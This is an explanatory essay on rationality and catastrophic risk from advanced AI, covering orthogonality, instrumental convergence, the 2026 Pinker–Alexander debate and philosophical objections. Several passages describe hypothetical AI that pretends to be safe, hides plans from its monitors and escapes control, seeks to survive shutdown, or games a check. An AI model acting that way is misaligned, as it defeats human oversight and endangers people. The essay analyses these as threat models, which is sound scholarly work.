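# Rationality and catastrophic risk from advanced AI agents

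## What "rational" means in the argument about AI

Some researchers and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Others think the danger is far smaller, or that fearing it is a mistake. Both camps often talk about rationality, but they use the word for different things. Some skeptics say that worried people reason badly. Others argue that a truly rational machine would have no reason to do such harm. The usual reply is that a machine could reason superbly and do it anyway, because good reasoning does not determine the machine's goals.

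The quarrel continued in the autumn of 2026. In September the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) accepted in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that AI's dangers are real, but warned that "doomerism" about them may be counterproductive. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied ten days later with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In November, Pinker (2026) wrote about intelligence, altruism, rationality and the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Michael Shermer (2026) then interviewed Pinker for the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. The first question is about machines and the second is about the people who judge them. They are easy to confuse, partly because "rational" is used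 in discussing both.

### Agents and their goals

Most of the worry concerns AI agents, which are systems that have goals, form beliefs about the world and act in the ways they expect to achieve those goals. A language model that only answers questions is a weak example. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes a better one, in which a user gives a language model an objective in plain words, the model draws up a plan, and the software around it carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in.

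An agent can have a goal in this sense without having feelings. Armstrong's rough test, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, is whether the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of tax returns, which hardly anyone has an urge to fill out, but which people complete to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people want to stay alive for its own sake, whereas a machine might place no final value on its survival and still try to survive because it cannot finish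 its work if it is switched off.

### Good means and good goals

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to one's goals, whatever the goals are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of deciding to give up smoking, after which it is rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a case from the philosopher John Broome. A hotel guest wants to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the window is the only way out, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive. The guest has no false beliefs and is irrational only in failing to take the means to the goal.

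Instrumental rationality does not guarantee success. Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and pours petrol from a bottle they believe contains gin. They are wrong about the bottle, but their choice is still instrumentally rational because it fits what they want and believe.

Suppose a man wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will start one, and presses it. The encyclopedia's entry uses this case to separate two meanings of "rational". The man is rational by the instrumental standard, because his intentions and beliefs fit together perfectly. Many people would still say that he had no good reason to press the button, because nobody has good reason to want a nuclear war. They are applying a standard of substantive rationality, which requires reasonable goals as well as good means to them.

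Philosophers often use "substantive rationality" a little more broadly, to mean responding properly to reasons of any kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives examples of failing to do this, including believing in astrology and betting one's life savings on a horse. Some philosophers, such as Broome, reserve the word "rationality" for having attitudes that fit together. It is unclear how much of this dispute is about words. The important difference for AI is that final goals can be irrational by the substantive standard but not by the instrumental one.

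The two traditions go back to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, while Kant held that reason also issues commands that bind people whatever they happen to want. (Hume is an awkward patron for the instrumental view, since some scholars read him as denying that any desire or action can be reasonable or unreasonable, even a bad choice of means.)

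Worsnip argues in *Immorality and Irrationality* that gross immorality involves a failure to respond to reasons, but need not involve any clash among a person's own beliefs, intentions and preferences. On the second point Worsnip agrees with the philosopher Philippa Foot, who wrote that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". If that is right, people who call a murderous machine irrational and people who call it perfectly rational may both be correct, because they apply different standards. But only the instrumental standard helps much with predicting what the machine will do.

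Pinker, a leading sceptic of AI doom, starts from the instrumental definition. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, a group that brings together religion and science, he described rationality as the use of knowledge to pursue a goal, and added that the goal can be love or beauty. He also granted Hume's point about the finger, as a point of logic. He and the people he criticises therefore begin from nearly the same definition, so their disagreement must arise later in the argument.

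Rationality is distinct from several qualities that people associate with it in ordinary speech. The closest of these is intelligence. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. He gives the example of an imaginary man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains in the normal way except that he does not mind any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and says only that such a man could be extremely intelligent. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people also use "intelligence" for a wider general ability that includes reflecting on one's goals and revising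 them. If an argument about AI uses the narrow meaning in one step and the wide meaning in the next, its conclusion may not follow.

Kindness is even less a part of being rational. Armstrong points to famous scientists, who were all clever but whose ethics were "all over the map": Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. These examples are hand-picked and human, so they are only weak evidence about machines, but they do show that someone can be both brilliant and cruel.

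Calm is not a sign of reason either, since the guest on the windowsill was perfectly calm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, fear is fitting when danger is close and irrational when a person knows that the thing they fear is harmless. Sanity is also different from rationality. Most people would call the man with the nuclear button mad, but he chose his means faultlessly. Conversely, Pinker observes that many believers in outlandish conspiracy theories hold down jobs and get their children to school on time.

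### A choice with numbers

Agents rarely know exactly how things will turn out, so a theory of good choice has to account for chance. The standard theory uses expected utility, where utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Under this theory, a rational agent makes the choice with the highest expected utility. Müller and Cannon note that AI researchers have traditionally assumed this theory.

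Imagine two AI systems, each running an identical chemical plant beside a town of 500 people. Each must decide whether to run its plant through the night or stop it for a safety inspection. They have the same sensor readings, and both estimate a 10% chance of a leak if the plant keeps running. One system, Output, has the final goal of making as many tonnes of product as possible. The other, Health, has the final goal of keeping as many residents as possible unharmed.

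| Choice | What happens | Probability | Tonnes made | Residents unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | No leak | 0.9 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Keep running | Leak | 0.1 | 400 | 300 |
| Stop for inspection | No leak | 1.0 | 700 | 500 |

For Output, running the plant gives an expected (0.9 × 1,000) + (0.1 × 400) = 940 tonnes, while stopping gives a certain 700, so Output keeps the plant running. For Health, running the plant gives an expected (0.9 × 500) + (0.1 × 300) = 480 unharmed residents, while stopping gives a certain 500, so Health stops the plant.

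Neither system has misjudged the odds or made an arithmetic error. Making Output more intelligent would not help the town much, because it would estimate the risk more accurately but still choose whatever produced the most tonnage. Output does take leaks into account, since a leak reduces production by 600 tonnes. If the chance of a leak rose above 50%, the expected production from running the plant would fall below 700 tonnes, and Output would stop the plant too. Someone who watched the two systems only on very dangerous nights would see both act cautiously and might well conclude that they had the same goal.

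Tarsney points out that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. The theory constrains how an agent gets from its goals and beliefs to its choices, but not which goals it has. Some philosophers criticise the theory because they think a rational agent may settle for what is good enough, or may give bad outcomes more weight than the formula allows. A separate question is how coherent an agent is, meaning how closely its choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes. Real AI systems may not be very coherent.

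The residents' obvious complaint is that Output is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers or the people it affects would not want it to have. Armstrong remarks that programmers often give a machine exactly the goal they wrote down and realise only later that it was not the goal they wanted. The plant's owners may have asked for tonnes of product and assumed that nobody would poison a town to produce them.

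An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future, so a poisoned town is a disaster but falls far short of one. "Catastrophic risk" is broader and also covers very large and lasting damage that humanity survives. People can accept that AI poses a catastrophic risk and still doubt that it poses an existential one. Müller and Cannon think that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage, but that the standard argument for existential risk fails.

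### Irrational people and irrational machines

When someone in this debate uses the word "irrational", it helps to ask who is supposed to be irrational.

In the argument about AI, "irrational" can describe a person judging the risk or the machine that might cause the harm. Applied to the person, it is a complaint about belief, meaning that they think the danger is larger or smaller than the evidence supports, perhaps because of a bias or because everyone around them thinks so. If the machine is called irrational, the complaint is about action. It can mean that the machine chooses badly given its own goals, or that its goals are bad.

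These charges are independent. Someone who learned to fear AI from films may have no good grounds for the fear, but AI may still be dangerous, just as the chance of a leak at the plant does not depend on why the townspeople worry about it. A level-headed observer may look at the evidence and conclude that the danger is real, or that it is slight.

A person can understand how people misjudge risk and still be wrong about how AI agents would behave, or the reverse. A psychologist might show convincingly that the public overrates vivid dangers, but wrongly assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have reasonable goals. An engineer might understand that an intelligent machine can have a terrible goal, but settle on a 90% chance of extinction mainly because their friends did.

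People who argue about AI and rationality mostly hold one of three views, or some mixture of them:

- The fear of an AI catastrophe is largely a product of human psychology, which makes the danger look bigger than the evidence does.
- A truly rational machine would hold back, either because reason would lead it to treat people well or because harming them would be against its interests.
- A machine can be fully rational in the instrumental sense and still cause a catastrophe, because more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis) and because some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals (instrumental convergence).

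People often combine these views because the psychological view is mainly about humans and the other two are about machines. Someone can consistently think that biased people exaggerate the danger and that a rational machine with a bad goal would be dangerous.

The people who hold these views disagree about three things. The first is whether rationality leads an agent to seek power on a catastrophic scale, where power means the ability to achieve its goals, whatever they turn out to be. The second is whether advanced AI systems will be rational agents. The third is which group's judgement of the risk is distorted, the people who fear AI or the people who don't.

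## The view that fear of AI comes from human psychology

On this view, fear of an AI catastrophe comes mostly from human psychology and much less from evidence about AI. The view's best-known defender is Pinker, who makes two main arguments. The first is that people imagine machines as having the drive for dominance that humans evolved. The second is that people treat intelligence as a single substance and assume that anything with enough of it would have unlimited power. Both arguments are about mistakes in human thinking, but Pinker also uses them to draw conclusions about how machines will behave.

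### Wariness of strangers

*Irrational AI-nxiety*, a 2017 Quillette article by a psychologist, gives an evolutionary account of the fear. Before courts and states existed, people often settled disputes by violence, and any stranger was a possible threat. Natural selection would have favoured people who grew wary at small signs of unfamiliar minds, such as an abandoned campsite or tracks in the dirt. This wariness should also increase with the strangers' apparent abilities, so finding a sophisticated weapon is scarier than finding a fishing pole. The article suggests this may be why people worry most about very capable AI.

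The evidence for this comes from aliens and ghosts. Aliens in science fiction cross the galaxy to seize land and resources, which are things that humans want. In ghost stories, dying turns a normal person into a remorseless psychopath whose memory and language are otherwise intact. Nobody has a good reason to expect either kind of mind to be hostile, but people assume it anyway. That does suggest that people find it easy to imagine hostile minds. It is weak evidence about the fear of AI, though, because storytellers have their own reasons to prefer dangerous aliens. (A contented ghost makes for a dull ghost story.)

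Other early sceptics called the fear baseless without relying much on evolutionary psychology. In 2015, an essayist on Edge, a website of short essays by scientists and other thinkers, called it irrational, arguing that only real evolution could produce a self-aware machine whose thinking was truly alien to ours. Human thought took about two billion years to evolve, on a whole planet's worth of living matter. The essayist estimated that even if evolution in silicon ran a hundred or a thousand times faster, such a machine would be roughly a million years away.

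The essayist admitted that this was a back-of-the-envelope calculation and might be wrong. It may be right about self-awareness, but it is a poor guide to what machines can do, since engineers have produced very capable systems in a few years by training them. A machine can also pursue a goal, and do harm in the process, without being self-aware.

In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Floridi (2016) compared people who worry about AI to someone who panics about monsters in a dark room instead of turning on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. He called true AI "utterly implausible", but he also described believers and disbelievers in it as members of two churches, and thought both were mistaken.

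### The drive for dominance

Pinker gave the fullest early version of the psychological view in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from which he adapted the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. He starts with the history behind the fear. Humans have used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate other animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones. This history seems to imply that a machine much smarter than us would do the same to us.

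Pinker thinks this inference confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans got their goals from natural selection, a competitive process, so human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources. A machine that people designed need not have that desire. It could be like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker also compares AI to jet planes, which fly better than eagles but which nobody expects to carry off cattle.

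The psychologist in Quillette gave a biological argument for the same conclusion. Pandas and sloths are far cleverer than wasps but much less aggressive. Aggression is a complex adaptation that takes thousands or millions of years of selection to build and lasts only while it is useful, so it would not appear in a machine by accident. AI is better compared to dogs, which people bred to be tame and useful.

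Pinker is right that being clever does not make something want to conquer. Bostrom, whose scenarios Pinker ridicules, agrees, and his orthogonality thesis is very close to Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence. Pinker infers from this claim that we have no reason to expect a clever machine to be a conqueror, while people who fear AI infer that we have no reason to expect it to be kind. We can't tell from either inference what goals real machines will have, because that depends on how they acquire them.

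Pinker answered that people would design them. This was a reasonable description of most software in 2018, but it fits current systems less well. According to *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that modern AI is more grown than designed. Engineers build a huge network of adjustable numbers, and a training process adjusts them using books, scientific papers, conversations and computer code. The engineers don't write the rules by which the model talks or reasons, and they can't read those rules line by line afterwards.

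Training is still very different from natural selection. Models do not compete for food or mates, so Pinker may well be right that they won't develop a primate's urge to dominate. But they can pick up bad behaviour in other ways. They learn from human writing, which is full of people who want power. In 2016 Floridi cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company removed from Twitter after 16 hours because it had begun to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust. Floridi thought the episode showed how trivial AI was, since Tay had merely absorbed the nasty messages people sent it, but it also shows that a system can produce hostile output without being designed to.

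The comparison with dogs has a similar problem. Breeders had thousands of years to notice aggressive dogs and avoid breeding them. No dog was clever enough to hide its temper from its breeder.

### Intelligence as a mechanism

Pinker's other argument is about how much a machine could do, so it would matter even if the machine had dangerous goals. He thinks that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a magic potion that lets a creature solve more problems the more it has, and all of them if it has enough. In his view intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets", each containing knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have gadgets for finding food, winning friends and bringing up children, and computers can have gadgets for simulating the climate or sorting millions of accounting records. There is therefore, he argues, no single scale on which a machine passes human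 intelligence and continues upward to omniscience.

Pinker also argues that thinking faster isn't enough to gain knowledge, because someone has to test explanations against the world. For example, a machine might think of a thousand new drugs in an hour, but it would still take years to find out what they do to patients. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam on the same problem in chip-making. An AI might design a better processor for itself, but somebody would then have to manufacture it, in plants that need enormous amounts of energy, materials from around the world and tightly controlled air. Pinker writes that without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat".

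This is a good argument against stories in which a machine becomes all-powerful within hours. It is less effective against the claim that AI is dangerous, because a mechanism that solves only a handful of problems can still do great harm. Viruses, for example, have killed many millions of people.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

Pinker and Alexander had disagreed about this for years. In 2022 they joined the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Gary Marcus and others in an email discussion about whether language models would keep improving as companies made them larger. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalled that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

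In 2023 Pinker more directly criticised the community worried about AI, in remarks reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He said that its discussions were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and other sources of knowledge. He also accused its members of habitually starting from a couple of assumptions and then reasoning abstractly, adding one dubious assumption after another.

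By September 2026, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told viewers not to worry about that scenario and argued that constant attention to such fantasies was making AI's real harms worse.

On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough. He also accused Pinker of spreading claims that people who fear AI do so because they are male, or that nobody should trust such people because they live unconventional lives.

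Pinker declined on 26 September. He wrote that formal debates reward "zingers and gotchas" and are a spectator sport. He apologised for any offence, denied having called Alexander paranoid, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. But he still called most of the scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the AI that consumes human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He also restated his argument about mechanisms.

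Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. He then argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will be more intelligent than people. He granted that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so just below the human level.

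He added that Pinker had repeatedly expected progress to stall. In the 2022 discussion, Marcus had pointed out that GPT-3 could not correctly count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such errors, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that models at the time could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

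Pinker published his long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. It opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to be safe, makes the world rich, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker points out that Alexander takes this scenario seriously, having put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

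Pinker then lists what would have to happen for AI to kill everyone:

1. Somebody builds an AI that can invent such weapons on its own.
2. It forms the goal, or at least a subgoal, of killing every human being.
3. It hides this from the engineers who test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It gets the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on remote islands and in submarines.
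5. It defeats governments, armies, public health systems, other AI systems and everyone else who wants to live.
6. It carries out the whole plan flawlessly in a world full of surprises.

He calculates that each of the six steps would need a probability of about 82% for the combined probability to reach 30%. If each step had a 50% chance, the combined probability would be less than 2%.

The multiplication is correct, but it only works if each figure is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. An AI that could invent the weapons would probably also be good at hiding its plans and getting round resistance, so the later probabilities might be high. The list also covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out an AI that kills people as a side effect of something else, and a permanent loss of human control that most people survive, which would still be an existential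 catastrophe. Pinker's calculation works better against detailed stories like *AI 2027*, because each detail that makes such a story more vivid also makes it less likely to come true exactly as told.

Alexander and Pinker disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, notes that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. They differ on how likely the worst outcome is, and Robbins quotes Pinker describing Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points".

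### How the argument about mechanisms has held up

The leading AI models are no longer as narrow as the systems Pinker described in 2018. One of his examples was a program that captioned a photograph of an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. Others were game-playing programs that could not cope with the slightest change in the scoring rules. He called each system "an idiot savant" with little ability to handle problems it was not built for. Alexander observes that among current models, those best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. An internal OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow.

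People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander cites studies that found a similar pattern in rats and primates. He thinks AI models show it too, and that it therefore makes sense to call one model smarter than another.

Alexander's evidence from AI is weaker than it looks in one respect, because any two things that improve over time will be correlated. Cars have become faster, safer and more comfortable over the last century, but nobody thinks a single hidden quality explains all three. Companies train each new generation of models with more computing power and data, so many abilities could rise together even if Pinker is right that intelligence is a box of gadgets. But Alexander's argument only requires the next generation to be better at most things, and so far each one has been.

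In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of Alexander's picture. He suggests that arguments over *g*, and the bad objections people raised to it, have primed some people to see intelligence as one scale running across all species and machines. That may be why they find the idea natural, but the models have still improved at translation and mathematics together.

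Pinker's point about experiments has held up better. Mathematicians can check a proof without running experiments, so success with Navier-Stokes is strong evidence that machine reasoning does not stop at the human level, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a machine could learn things that only experiments reveal. People also need experiments to learn such things, and they still built nuclear weapons. AI agents can also run experiments, or ask people to run them. To be dangerous, a machine would only need to be better than its opponents at the things that mattered in a particular conflict, which is far less than omniscience.

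A lot depends on how much people help AI. According to Robbins, Pinker sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. That disagreement is mostly about people and institutions, so a theory of intelligence won't settle it.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if the psychologist in *Irrational AI-nxiety* is right that people fear AI because their ancestors feared strangers, it would not follow that AI is safe. Concluding that it is would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from.

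The psychologist gives the example of a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, which makes people's palms sweat even though it is completely safe, because their minds evolved in a world without such walkways. But we know from engineering that the walkway is safe, not from studying sweaty palms. The evolutionary story explains why people stay frightened after they learn they are safe, but it can't show that they are safe. With advanced AI, people are arguing about the engineering question of whether it is safe.

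The origin of a belief matters when someone offers the belief as evidence. Suppose a listener who knows little about AI puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, then hears that an expert is worried. If such an expert would worry 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it was not, the worry is three times as likely if the danger is real, and the listener should raise the estimate to 25%. If a bias would make the expert worry 80% of the time even when there was no danger, the listener should raise the estimate only to about 11%.

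The bias makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but does not turn it into evidence of safety. The estimate would fall below 10% only if experts were less likely to worry when the danger was real than when it was not. If a hundred experts share the same bias, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of a hundred independent people. The psychological view can show, at most, that expert testimony is weak evidence, but this matters because many people can judge AI only by listening to experts.

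Psychological explanations can be applied to people who dismiss the danger of AI as well as to those who fear it. They also have to fit the facts about who is worried. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts outside the AI companies are just as concerned as those inside them, which makes it hard to explain the worry by commercial motives alone.

None of this affects an argument that the listener can check. The quality of the reasons for thinking that a certain kind of machine would be dangerous doesn't depend on who gives them. Pinker's complaint that worried people pile up dubious assumptions is therefore more useful than a theory about the fear of strangers, because it draws attention to the assumptions themselves.

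### Danger without a wish to dominate

The assumptions behind these scenarios usually don't include a drive for dominance. The AI in *AI 2027* exterminates people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its expansion, and the paperclip AI is trying to make paperclips. These stories may be far-fetched, but neither depends on a machine that enjoys power or resents its makers. Perhaps some of the people who find them convincing are unconsciously picturing a tyrant, but that doesn't change the argument.

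Output, the system that ran a chemical plant in the earlier example, put the town at risk without any urge to dominate it. A machine with the gentle temperament of a sloth or a dog would have posed the same risk if the town had asked it to maximise tonnage in the same way, unless its temperament changed what it was trying to achieve.

Pinker also considers a version of the worry in which the AI has no malice. He compares it to the stories of King Midas and of the genie who grants three wishes. In his example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because it does not care who drowns. His argument about evolved dominance does not answer this version, and he argues separately that a machine clever enough to be so dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what people meant.

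## The view that reason would lead a machine to act well

Pinker's point about understanding is one of two arguments that a machine's own intelligence would stop it from doing terrible things. The other is older and more ambitious. Its defenders think that some things really are right and others wrong, that a good enough reasoner would work out which, and that anyone who truly understood this would do what is right. If so, a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking, would be better than people at ethics as well as engineering.

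### The argument from moral truth

The older argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone happens to want.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. A rational agent that sees what it ought to do is moved to do it.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung credits a version of this argument to the mathematician Olle Häggström. If the premises are true, a superintelligence would have a motive to act morally, whatever its makers had told it to do.

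Kant believed something like all three. As Müller and Cannon read him, he held that more rational beings understand morality better and are more strongly motivated to follow it. The best-known recent defender of moral truths is Parfit, who used the example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays to argue that some preferences are irrational even if they are perfectly consistent. Parfit also believed that people who knew the relevant facts and thought about them without distortion would largely agree about ethics, but he was writing about people, who already have a lot in common.

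Müller and Cannon support the premise that a superintelligence would find out what is right. Humans reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. Even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could decide, on reflection, to care about something else. A machine that thought much better than we do should be able to do the same.

A few writers have tried to reach a similar conclusion from consistency alone. Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of every other agent. Gewirth reasoned that an agent needs some freedom and well-being to pursue any goal. He thought the agent must therefore claim a right to them, and that it would contradict itself if it denied the same right to others. In 2013 the linguist András Kornai proposed this argument as a starting point for work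 on moral AI. Critics usually attack the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. A machine might need electricity, and go to great lengths to get it, without thinking that anyone would wrong it by cutting the power. If it never claims a right, it can ignore other agents' rights without contradicting itself.

Many specialists accept some of the three premises, but fewer accept all of them. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who study the foundations of ethics, in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are moral truths, and about 41% towards the view that moral judgements motivate. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The true share is probably lower because, according to Dung, believers in moral truths are especially likely to deny that moral judgements have to motivate.

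The premise that a superintelligence would discover moral truths is also open to doubt. Physicists can test their theories with experiments, but people who reason about ethics mostly check whether their views fit together. Someone who starts from monstrous views could remove every inconsistency and still hold monstrous views. Learning more facts might not help either, since Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, already knows all the facts about Tuesdays. A believer in moral truth can answer that mathematicians also discover truths without experiments, and that machines have become very good at mathematics. But mathematicians who disagree about a proof can check it line by line, and nobody has found a comparable way to settle whether animals matter as much as people.

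Even a machine that found the moral truth and followed it might not be safe for us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might be persuaded by them, though perhaps without harming anyone. Dung says that if extinction really were the morally best outcome, we arguably should not resist it. (Many people would presumably resist anyway.)

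### The orthogonality thesis

The standard reply to the argument from moral truth is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can, in principle, be combined with "more or less any final goal". For example, a machine could devote superhuman intelligence to counting grains of sand.

Bostrom does not deny that there are moral truths, and he does not rely on Hume's theory that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, although that theory would help him. Even if moral beliefs can motivate an agent, it might have other desires strong enough to override them. And even if a fully rational agent would always see what is right and do it, a machine could lack the part of rationality that this requires and still be excellent at choosing means to its ends. It would be instrumentally but not substantively rational, and instrumental rationality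 is enough to carry out a dangerous plan.

Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. The original is false if taken literally, because an agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was would never get much done.

One of his arguments is based on how people can design agents. A designer can give a machine one part that scores outcomes and another that searches for actions with high scores. The search works the same way whatever outcomes score highly, so the designer could replace a score for cured patients with one for paperclips and change nothing else. Output and Health, the two systems that ran chemical plants, differed in just this way.

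Armstrong also asks what someone would have to believe to deny the thesis. If no highly capable agent could have the final goal of making paperclips, then a society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to design one would have to fail. Neither training nor evolution could produce one. And because a society can also be an agent, a rich society that badly wanted paperclips would be unable to make very many of them. That last claim is especially hard to believe, given what people have achieved in pursuit of strange goals.

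Human employment also suggests that intelligence does not ensure good conduct. People apply considerable intelligence to tasks they would never do for their own sake, from writing press releases they disagree with to organising the logistics of genocide. They do it for the money, but Armstrong suggests that a single machine could combine employer and employee. A simple part would check whether the task was getting done, and a clever part would work to pass that check.

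His simpler argument concerns oracles, AIs that accurately answer questions about the world, including what would happen if someone did a certain thing. Anyone with an oracle could attach it to a much less intelligent agent with a bad goal. The agent would ask the oracle which of its options would best serve the goal, and then choose that one. The combined system would be superintelligent and have the bad goal. A defender of moral convergence has to reply that nobody could build an oracle, or that any oracle would refuse to help. Current language models often refuse harmful requests, which makes the second reply somewhat plausible, but they refuse because companies train them to, and a company could train them differently.

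Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for machines that people build. It might be impossible to build a superintelligent machine with certain goals, or all superintelligent machines might end up with one of a few goals, such as following the true morality. He finds the second possibility very unlikely. A builder with immoral aims who expected the machine to become moral would do everything possible to prevent it, and every such attempt would have to fail. Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

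The joke is the part of the argument most open to attack. A chess computer considers only chess moves, which is why it doesn't feed the hungry and also why it doesn't take over the world.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon base their objection on this point. In their reconstruction, the argument for existential risk has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but that no single reading makes both true.

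A machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and Müller and Cannon think this includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the orthogonality thesis is true only if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, which doesn't include questioning the goal, so they conclude that the argument for catastrophic risk uses the word in two senses.

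Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary descendant of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In stories about dangerous AI, such a machine can work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. It can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. But it apparently can't realise that winning by good play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can realise so much could not realise these things too.

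It is reasonable to draw the line between asking how to achieve a goal and asking whether the goal is worthwhile. Robbing a bank and avoiding the off switch are both ways to win more games of Go. A machine can search widely for such methods, and learn about banks, electricity and human psychology along the way, without ever needing to ask whether winning at Go is worthwhile. It could even ask that question, answer it correctly, and still rob the bank.

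Dung's reply is roughly that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher who ever lived and still not care what it morally ought to do. The argument for danger can then use "intelligence" in the general sense throughout, as long as general intelligence does not include being motivated by one's moral conclusions.

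Müller and Cannon anticipate this move and object that anyone who makes it has to show that moral insight is possible without moral motivation. They also think the move amounts to giving up the orthogonality thesis. The first objection is fair, but the second seems to be mostly about wording, since Dung thinks the move states what the thesis meant all along.

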